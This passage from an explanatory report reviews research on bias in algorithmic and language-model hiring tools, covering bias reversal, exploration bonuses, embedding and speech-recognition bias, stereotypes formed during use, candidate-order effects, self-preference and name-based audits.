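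Bias reversal also happens only under certain conditions. The recruiters must discriminate by applying a higher bar to group B, and they must act on useful information that the records lack. The employer must measure performance without bias, unlike the managers in the previous section who overlooked good work by group B. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, so including the school district as an input helps group B here, although it harmed group B when the label was "was advanced". If the inputs reveal group membership only partly, the effect can go in either direction.

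Even when the conditions hold, the scores are wrong. The true average is 0.50 in both groups, so the model overrates group A by 0.25 and group B by 0.35, and people from group A lose places to equally able people from group B. Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records of police stops in New York, not on hiring. They deleted some searches from the records to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband rated fewer African Americans as high-risk, while models trained on the other two kinds of label rated more of them as high-risk.

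### Inconsistent recruiters as accidental experiments

Rambachan and Roth's theory requires recruiters to know something useful that isn't in the data. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, the economist Bo Cowgill (2019) assumes instead that the unrecorded part of recruiters' decisions is random. For example, a recruiter who normally rejects graduates of little-known colleges may interview one because the weather is good or her sports team has won. Cowgill compares such decisions to accidental experiments, because they produce evidence about candidates the employer would otherwise have rejected.

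In his model, a recruiter chooses between a stronger candidate, who would pass the interview with probability p₁, and a weaker one, who would pass with probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker candidate but picks the stronger one a share q of the time, at most half, because of random influences. The training label is "received an offer", and everyone without an interview counts as a failure. A model trained on many such choices learns a score of q·p₁ for the stronger type and (1 − q)·p₀ for the weaker, and then always picks the type with the higher score. It picks the stronger type if

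q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

With p₁ at 0.6 and p₀ at 0.3, the model picks the stronger type only if q is above one third. If recruiters pick the stronger type 40% of the time, that type scores 0.24 and the weaker type scores 0.18, so the model always picks the stronger type. If recruiters pick the stronger type only 20% of the time, the scores are 0.12 and 0.24, so the model never picks it and does worse than the recruiters.

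The formula also shows that this argument is weaker when the two types are close in ability, because q then has to be close to one half, which means that recruiters would have to choose almost at random. For equally able groups, like the insurer's, any bias makes the model always choose the favoured group. Inconsistency therefore corrects discrimination that loses the employer a lot of talent, but does little to protect people who are only as good as those hired.

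Cowgill uses the label that counts rejected applicants as failures, and Rambachan and Roth found that models trained on that label inherit bias. The two results are compatible because Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on the decisions of more and less biased recruiters, while Cowgill compares a model with the recruiters whose decisions it was trained on. A model can be biased and still be less biased than those recruiters. If recruiters deduct 20 points for a career gap and the tool deducts 5, applicants with gaps are better off with the tool, even though an inspection of it would find a penalty. Cowgill also concludes that experts may supply poor training data if their bias is very consistent.

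*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes a test of a CV-screening model in live hiring for software engineers at a large company. The company trained the model on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer. Over roughly a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A virtual coin toss decided which of the 800 got an interview automatically and which went to the company's human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

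Screeners interviewed about half of the 800 on their own judgement, and the coin toss raised that share by about 30 percentage points. The additional candidates, whom screeners would have rejected, passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. When screeners saw the model's choice before giving their own, they agreed with it in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged independently.

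Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, people without a referral and graduates of non-elite colleges. This is important evidence against the view that a model trained on past decisions must be worse than the people who made them. But the paper gives no figures for women or racial minorities, and its sections on differences between groups and on the role of noise are blank. The experiment also used the model only to add interviews, never to deny one to a candidate the screeners wanted to see, so the results don't show what would happen if the model replaced the screeners. A separate field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later employment success substantially better than recruiters did.

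### A bonus for uncertainty

An employer can also experiment deliberately. The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman designed the algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* to do this by scoring each applicant as

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose combination of education, experience and other traits is rare in the training data. Suppose two people each have an estimated chance of 10%, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point for one and 4 for the other. With the bonus for uncertainty added, their scores are about 12% and 18%, so the less familiar applicant gets the interview. The result goes into the training data, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks. If those applicants do badly in interviews, the algorithm stops choosing them.

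The Fortune 500 firm's data covered 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between 2016 and early 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. The economists trained a standard supervised model and the exploration model on the first two years. Each model then selected as many of the later applicants as the recruiters had, and was updated after every 100 applicants.

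| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants. The standard model more than halved their share of interviews but increased women's share, so the same model can reduce one gap and widen another.

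The theory of bias reversal does not easily explain that result. The standard model learned only from the outcomes of people the firm had interviewed, and under the theory such training should favour a group held to a higher bar. A likely explanation is that the recruiters had no useful private information. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and those chosen by strict screeners did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. The label may also have been biased, since it depended on the firm's own interviewers.

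The demographic results are counts, but the hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates, because many of the people the models chose were never interviewed. The economists inferred their chances from interviewed applicants with similar records. Results for the interviewed applicants themselves point in the same direction. The exploration model and a model of the recruiters' preferences each picked the top half of this group. The firm had hired 17% of those picked only by the exploration model and 6% of those picked only by the recruiters' model. A third check used borderline applicants who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient screener. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

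An employer using the exploration model might face a claim of disparate treatment, because the model used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs. Without those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, because the model no longer counted being Asian as a common trait and gave these applicants larger bonuses for their less usual education and work histories.

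These results all come from past records, unlike those of Cowgill's experiment. No applicant got an interview because of either model, and the models could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed. The economists also ran a simulation in which they altered the outcomes so that Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed during 2018. The exploration model soon selected almost only Black applicants. The standard model took much longer to detect the improvement because it so rarely selected Black applicants.

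## What new sources of bias does deep learning bring?

The insurer's model used inputs that a developer had picked, such as a skills test and a school district. The developer could check each input and delete any that were proxies. This is no longer possible with deep learning. A deep neural network takes in the whole text of a CV, or the sound and pictures of a recorded interview. Training then finds the combinations of words, sounds or pixels that help to predict the label. Engineers call these combinations learned features. A network can have many thousands of them, and few correspond to anything a person would name.

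Training a deep network from scratch takes far more data than most employers have. Vendors therefore usually start with a network that another company has trained on text, images or speech unconnected with the employer. They then train it further on the employer's records or, as is common with language models, use it unchanged. As a result, the tool can contain associations that are not in the employer's records. Language models can also develop biases during use, based on a few early outcomes, the order of the candidates or the style of an application.

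### Associations borrowed from other text

To process text, a network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. This helps the insurer, because a model that learns from its records that "negotiated" is a good sign in a CV will also respond to "bargained", even if no past applicant used that word. But associations with sex or race spread between words in the same way.

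Suppose, as a great simplification, that an embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how much a word has to do with hobbies, and the second measures how male the words around it usually are. "Rugby" is (1, 1), "chess" is (1, 0) and "netball" is (1, −1). The insurer's recruiters favoured men, so to fit their records the model must score CVs that mention rugby 0.10 higher than CVs that mention chess. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so the weight on the second number must be 0.10. A CV that mentions netball then scores 0.10 below one that mentions chess, although "netball" never appeared in the insurer's records. An older model that only counts words would have given "netball" no weight. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, so a developer can't just delete the one for maleness.

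De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured gender bias in classifiers that predict people's occupations from their biographies, a task close to what recruiters' search software does. They collected 397,340 English biographies from web pages, covering 28 occupations. They removed each biography's first sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One classifier used word counts, another averaged pretrained word embeddings, and a third was a neural network that started from the same embeddings.

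The word-counting classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so their share of the surgeons it recognised was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would therefore start with a pool that had an even smaller share of women than the profession. The same happened to men in occupations where they were the minority. Across the 28 occupations, women's share of an occupation correlated with their advantage over men in being correctly classified, at 0.82 to 0.86 depending on the classifier. The labels were the occupations stated in the biographies, not the judgements of prejudiced recruiters.

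De-Arteaga and her co-authors then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. To find out how much information about gender remained, they trained further models to guess it from the cleaned text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so that random guesses would be right half the time. The best model was right 68% of the time. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" revealed some people's gender, and too many other words were weakly correlated with gender to delete them all.

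An appendix to the study reports a result similar to the netball example. The cleaned biographies used to train one neural network did not contain the word "she". When the researchers tested this network on biographies that did contain the word, it gave "she" more weight than a network trained on the full text did. They attribute this to the ready-made embeddings, which already linked "she" to other words about women. An employer that removes gendered words from its training data but not from new applications could have the same problem.

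The study does not show that the classifiers always treated equally suitable people unequally. Male and female surgeons may describe themselves differently partly because they specialise in different things, and the classifiers identified occupations rather than choosing whom to interview. The technology is also old, but the general problem has carried over to language models, which learn far more from sources outside the employer. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) tested several mid-sized open-source models on 332,044 real job advertisements from India's national careers portal. None of the models had learned from the advertisers' past decisions. Yet according to The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025), most of them reproduced gender stereotypes and recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026)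 concludes from earlier studies that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

### Interviews scored from video and speech

A tool that scores recorded interviews often combines several models developed elsewhere. One turns speech into text, another measures tone of voice, and a third may track the face. Any transcription errors are passed on to the scoring model. If a candidate says "subrogation" and the transcript has "some irrigation", the scoring model has no access to the original word.

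Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Suppose every applicant gives the same answer, which includes six technical terms, and a hiring tool passes anyone with at least five of them in the transcript. If the recogniser misses these terms as often as other words, about 68% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants would pass, an impact ratio of 0.47. The example shows how a gap in transcription can become a larger gap in decisions, but it doesn't measure the gap today, because speech recognition has improved since 2020.

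The scoring model can add bias of its own. Köchling and colleagues (2020), in *Highly Accurate, But Still Discriminatory*, trained models on 10,000 video clips of people presenting themselves, each rated on whether the person should be invited to an interview. The models copied inequalities in the ratings. They also overestimated or underestimated the chances of groups with few examples in the training data, and it was hard to predict which. The insurer's model had the same small-sample problem with older employees, but these models looked accurate overall.

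For *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth and colleagues (2021) recorded mock interviews with 733 people and had trained raters judge how employable each person seemed. They then predicted these judgements from words, voice and appearance. Combining all three was only marginally more accurate than using words alone, and it increased bias. Removing features that differed between men and women reduced the bias but made the predictions somewhat less accurate, and it worked less well for visual features. The study supports scoring the transcript rather than the video, provided the transcript is accurate.

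Automated video interviews may disadvantage applicants who are deaf or have a speech impairment. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman. She had asked for human captioning in an automated video interview for a promotion, and after her rejection she was advised to practise "active listening". Both companies rejected the allegations. A single disputed case can't show how often this happens, and the usual comparison of selection rates would have trouble detecting it because most datasets include few disabled people.

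### Stereotypes that form during use

The associations described so far came from people's text, recordings or ratings. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) tested whether a language model would also stereotype groups it had read nothing about.

The experiment is based on a game from psychology. The model plays a hiring consultant in the invented Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a vacancy comes up and one new applicant from each village applies. The model picks one of the four, knowing nothing about them except their villages. It then learns whether the person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. Earlier choices and results stay in the conversation, so the model can learn from them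 without retraining. The vacancies cover 20 occupations, including lawyer, doctor, receptionist and janitor, grouped into four classes. The model isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

Whom the model picks therefore makes no difference to its expected total, which is 36 points out of 40. A model that sends all Tufa applicants into law and all Weki applicants into cleaning does as well as one that draws lots. To measure how far a model separates the groups, Wu and his co-authors calculated a stratification index. For one group, let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of its hires that fall into the four classes of job. The index is

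2 − H, where H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the hires are spread across the classes. A share of zero adds nothing to it. With four classes, H is 2 if the hires are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall into one class. The published scores average the index over the groups and over repeated games.

| Shares of a group's hires in the four classes | H | Index |
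|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2.00 |

Fair random assignment averaged 0.25 on the index, not zero, because each group gets only about ten jobs in a game. Ten hires divided 5, 2, 2 and 1 across four classes, for example, have an index of 0.24. People who played the game scored 0.84, so they also formed stereotypes. Frontier models averaged 1.39, the same as a group with 85% of its hires in one class and the rest in a second. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, reached 1.83.

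An early success can cause this. Suppose the model picks someone from Tufa for the first legal job and the person does well, as nine out of ten would. For the next legal job, the model picks another Tufa applicant, who probably does well too, so it never gets evidence that applicants from the other villages are just as good. An early failure has the opposite effect. In an example from Tech Brew, a model was told that one of its hires had not made a good doctor, which was pure chance. It then avoided that person's whole group for medical jobs and made its members janitors. Ordinary models can develop a similar feedback loop through retraining, but the insurer's loop began with a gap between the groups, while this one developed without a gap and within a single conversation.

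An employer would have trouble noticing this pattern. Nine in ten hires succeed whatever the model does, so performance figures look excellent. If the four villages get about ten jobs each, their overall selection rates are about equal and the impact ratio is close to 1. The employer would have to count hires separately for each class of job to see that one village supplies the lawyers and another the janitors.

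Wu and colleagues checked whether the models already associated the village names with certain jobs. They gave five of the models one vacancy at a time, with no earlier results to learn from, and calculated the index over 400 such choices for each model and style of prompt. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Choosing at random 400 times would give about 0.02, so some models probably started with slight leanings, but these were far too weak to explain the index of 1.39.

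The pattern changed when the researchers replaced the villages with "White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian", and chose jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52. The same group tended to end up in the same jobs from one game to the next, which suggests that the bias came from associations the models had already learned rather than from chance results in the early rounds.

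Sticking with a choice that works 90% of the time may be sensible when no other choice would do better, so the researchers also ran a version in which switching could help. Each village had a 90% chance of success at one class of job and chances of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best village for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did no better after 80 rounds. Differences this small are hard for anyone to detect in so few rounds, but the models segregated the villages anyway, without learning which was best at which job.

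#### Which remedies worked

Making success rarer helped, because with a 10% chance of success the first choice usually fails and the model has a reason to try someone else. The effect was often larger when the models could reason in writing before answering. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. But an employer can't choose how hard its jobs are. With more realistic chances of success, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, even GPT-4o, the fairest model in the 10% test, scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

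Information about the applicants also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, the researchers added each person's age and education, which lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo, which are barely relevant to where a person would settle well, still lowered it by 0.42. The models could apparently attribute a good or bad result to something other than the group. Even with age and education included, the index stayed at around 0.7 for Gemini and Claude.

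Instructions to be fair did much less than changing what the model was rewarded for. The researchers tried asking for fair decisions, telling the model that it valued equality, and describing Toma City as a place that values diversity. These instructions sometimes lowered the index, but not nearly as much as a bonus for variety. For each hire, the bonus was

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

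The variety bonus gives one extra point for a village's first lawyer, half a point for the next hire from that village in the same class, and a third of a point for the one after that. With this bonus, every model except Gemini scored below both fair random assignment and people who had the same incentive. Like the uncertainty bonus in *Hiring as Exploration*, the variety bonus makes it worthwhile to try people whom the first results would have ruled out. But it remains however much the model has learned. When Wu and his colleagues made each village suited to different jobs, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

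#### How close the game is to real screening

The frontier models in the study were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3. They were released in 2024 and 2025, and several newer generations have come out since. Within most of the families tested, newer or larger models separated the groups more than older or smaller ones, even though newer models do better on standard bias tests that ask one question at a time. If that trend has continued, current models would separate the groups at least as much, but the study did not test them.

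The game's applicants also have no CVs, so the model knows only which group each one belongs to. The experiment with age and education suggests that the effect would be weaker with full CVs, though probably not absent. The model also learns the result of each hire at once, whereas a real employer may wait a year for a first performance rating. Many screening tools assess each CV in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier applicants, so they can't form stereotypes in this way. The finding is more relevant to AI agents that handle a whole recruitment campaign and keep notes on how earlier hires turned out. Wu and his colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a common agent set-up, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool to make the hire, and the models still scored 1.11 and 1.42.

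### The order of the candidates

A language model that compares several CVs reads them one after the other, and the order can influence its choice. This effect was already obvious in early models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested choices in which a particular candidate should have had an even chance of being picked. In many of these choices, GPT-4 picked that candidate almost always or almost never, depending on the order of the list.

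Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They started with CVs that met all the requirements of 14 job descriptions from India, then made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding desirable qualifications, so they knew which of two CVs was better without relying on hiring decisions. Fifteen experts from the relevant sectors checked the pairs and agreed with the intended ranking 81% of the time. The models then compared each pair in both orders.

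All four models chose the better CV more often when it came second than when it came first. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often, and both chose it less than half the time when it came first. When four CVs were presented in all 24 possible orders, the best candidate was most likely to be chosen when last in the list, and less likely the nearer it was to the top.

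Other models favour the top of the list. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models rank sets of four applicants for jobs, loans or medical treatment. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places on average, equivalent to moving up one place in one list out of nine. This advantage was small, but at least comparable to any effect of the applicants' names in the same rankings. The bias may be stronger in longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not use hiring data, found that models' choices shifted towards the front as the number of options grew, although the right answers were spread evenly over the list.

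Whether a tool favours applicants listed first or last apparently depends on the model and the task, so an employer has to test its own tool. Order also affects human screeners. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) starts from the observation that they tend to favour whoever is at the top of a list.

If the order is random, this bias is unfair to individuals but doesn't favour any group. It favours one group when the order depends on group membership. Suppose a model compares equally good candidates, one from group A and one from group B, and picks the first of the two 60% of the time. In random order, each group wins half of the comparisons. But if an earlier tool sorted the list and put the candidate from group A first in 80% of the pairs, group A wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, and group B wins 44%. The ratio between them is 0.79, just below four-fifths, although the model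 doesn't use group membership.

The usual remedy is to the ask model several times, shuffling the candidates each time, and combine the answers. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this can substantially improve rankings without changing the model, though each repetition adds to the cost. An employer can also have the model score each CV separately. Roy and colleagues found that scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than decisions to shortlist or reject. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the CV every time.

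### Preference for a model's own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write their applications, and the employer may use the same model to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models write a new version of the summary at the top of 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. The work history, education and skills were left unchanged. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose which was stronger.

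After adjustment for measurable differences in writing quality, the larger models had a self-preference of between 67% and 82%. This measure is how often a model chose its own text minus how often it chose the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, would pick its own summary in about 91 of 100 comparable pairs. Statistical adjustment can miss aspects of good writing, so the researchers also asked people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 tended to choose their own version even when the human judges preferred the human-written one.

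In a simulation that shortlisted four of ten CVs, applicants who wrote their summaries with the employer's model were 23 to 60% more likely to be chosen than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own writing from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Having each model vote with two small models that had little self-preference worked better for all three models tested, reducing the preference to between 23% and 30%.

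The comparisons were an extreme test, because the models were given only two summaries of the same person and had to choose one. A recruiter's tool would also have the rest of the CV, and the applicants would differ in more than style. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of these models then scored the letters from 1 to 10, with and without the candidate's CV. Since every candidate had a letter from every model, the researchers could compare scores for the same person and job.

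When the scoring models saw only the cover letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most popular writer, 0.45 points above the average writer's, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, the least popular, 0.53 points below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. In that condition, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters the most, by 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favour its own at all. The models mostly rewarded measurable qualities, such as how closely a letter matched the wording of the job advertisement, and showed little sign of reacting to the writer's identity beyond that.

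Small differences in score can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the least favourable combination, the 25 strongest candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the strong candidates lost their places because of this difference in writing tools. About two more lost theirs because of random variation and the overlap between the two groups, which had the same effect when everyone used the same model. The effect of the writing tools was smaller for most combinations.

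Pagan and colleagues worry that people who can't pay for the better models, who are more likely to be poor, will lose out. This is plausible, but they did not measure who uses which model. They also did not include human-written letters in the comparison, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that applicants who write for themselves may be at a greater disadvantage. Neither a paired audit that changes only the name nor a bias audit by sex and race would reveal these disadvantages, because the employer doesn't usually know which applicants used a model, or which one.

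## Which groups do current language models favour, and why?

Most studies of bias in language models are paired audits that change the name on a CV, or the stated sex, race or disability. In 2024, one audit found a strong preference for white names. Most audits since then have found small advantages for women, and either no racial gap or a small advantage for Black candidates. The one large study that included disabled candidates found them at a disadvantage. But some audits contradict these findings, and GPT-3.5 has favoured opposite groups in different tests.

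### White names first

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a whole document into a list of numbers. An employer can use such a model to rank CVs by how similar their numbers are to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan added names typical of Black men, Black women, white men or white women to 554 CVs and compared them with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They then took the most similar 10% of CVs for each description. If names made no difference, every group would supply an equal share of that 10%.

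White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. Men's names had an advantage in 52% and women's in 11%. Black men did worst, and the models favoured white men over them in all 27 comparisons, one for each combination of model and occupation. These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how large the gaps were. With more than three million comparisons of CVs and job descriptions, even a small gap can be significant.

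The result also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used white names about as rare as the Black names, Black names had the advantage in 52% of the tests and white names in 22%. How common a name was may therefore have affected the results more than race did. This makes little difference to applicants with Black names, since white names are usually more common among real applicants too.

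*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten language models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in healthcare.

### Yes-or-no decisions by fourteen models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) followed the design of Kline, Rose and Walters' correspondence study of large US companies, but replaced the employers with language models. The researchers created 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. Each of 14 models was instructed to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

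A pair is informative only if the two applicants get different answers. With b for the number of pairs in which only the white applicant got a "yes", c for those in which only the Black applicant did, and n for all pairs, the gap is

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. That is close to the gap Kline and his co-authors found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Of those nine gaps, two of the smaller ones could be chance results, given how many models Gao and his co-authors tested.

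The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men, and ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for each model where the paper discusses both comparisons. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white names or men.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
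| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

A small gap between groups can hide a larger effect on individuals. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, and changing the applicant's name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It favoured the Black applicant in about 2,180 of these and the white applicant in about 1,460, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. For Gemma 4 31B, the answers differed in only 2% of pairs.

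Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal across model generations. The evidence for the later generation covers models from eight developers, but the evidence for the earlier one comes from a single model. Several of the later models are also small or inexpensive versions, and size seems to matter, since Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap while its smaller relative did. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models and required one-word answers from all 14 models, whereas an employer might let a model work through a CV before it decides. Newer generations have come out since the audit, whose latest model dates from April 2026.

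### Before and after post-training

Gao and his co-authors suspect that post-training caused the change, but their audit didn't test this. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested it in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated CVs from official data about each occupation, so they could quantify every candidate's education, experience, grades and skills. Each CV also stated the candidate's sex and race, and whether they reported a disability. A model read the job requirements and two CVs and had to pick one candidate.

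The two candidates always had different qualifications. To separate the effect of group membership, Wang and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the models' choices:

log( P(picks i) / P(picks j) ) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications)

The full version has a β for each of the three traits and a δ for each qualification, and allows for the order of the CVs. When two candidates have the same qualifications and only one is a woman, the odds that the language model picks her are e^β to 1. Across the 20 models with post-training, β was 0.119 for women. Since e^0.119 is 1.13, the models picked women 13% more often than equally qualified men, or about 53 times in 100. They picked Black candidates 8% more often than white ones (52 times in 100) and disabled candidates 6% less often than others (48 times in 100).

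All 20 models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others disfavoured them, but the average effect of disability was clearly negative. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and the advantage was larger in better-paid occupations.

Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, which gave Wang and colleagues ten pairs in which both versions have the same architecture. Their coefficients imply the following chances of being picked over an equally qualified candidate from the comparison group.

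| Candidate | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black, against white | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled, against not disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large because the effects were close to zero before post-training. The changes were about 2.5, 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points, respectively.

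Post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by between 235 and 352%. Before it, the models chose almost at random, and qualifications had little effect on their choices. The coefficients can be compared by converting them into years of education. Being a woman was worth about 1.2 years before post-training and 1.3 after, and being Black was worth 0.9 before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. The earlier values are rough because of that near-randomness, but they suggest that post-training mostly made the models respond more strongly to everything on the CV, and that the weight of group membership relative to qualifications changed little.

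The absolute effect is the one that matters to an employer, because tools normally use the post-trained version, and most of that effect appears only after post-training. A study of a different task also found that post-training shifts models towards women. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. In a sample of that text, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. When the version without post-training wrote about people in these occupations, it under-represented women slightly more than the text did. The post-trained versions under-represented women less, though they still linked occupations with the stereotypical sex.

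### Why disability is the exception

If post-training teaches models to favour groups that have faced discrimination, disabled candidates should benefit too. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose data are fully open. They classified 110,295 examples meant to teach the model safe behaviour. About 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender.

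They also measured how far changing one label in the prompt, for example from "not disabled" to "disabled", moved the model's internal numbers towards or away from picking the candidate. In the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, just before the model's answer, post-training shifted the effect of the label by +0.440 for Black candidates and +0.267 for women, but by −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive, but still the smallest of the three.

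The internal measurements show where in the model the groups diverge, but not why. The training data offer a plausible explanation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it by retraining a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty would disappear. Their data also cover only one model family and one type of example. They suggest another possible reason. Norms about race and sex mostly require people to ignore the trait, while disability law also requires employers to make adjustments, so a model that has learned to ignore race and sex may not do the same for disability.

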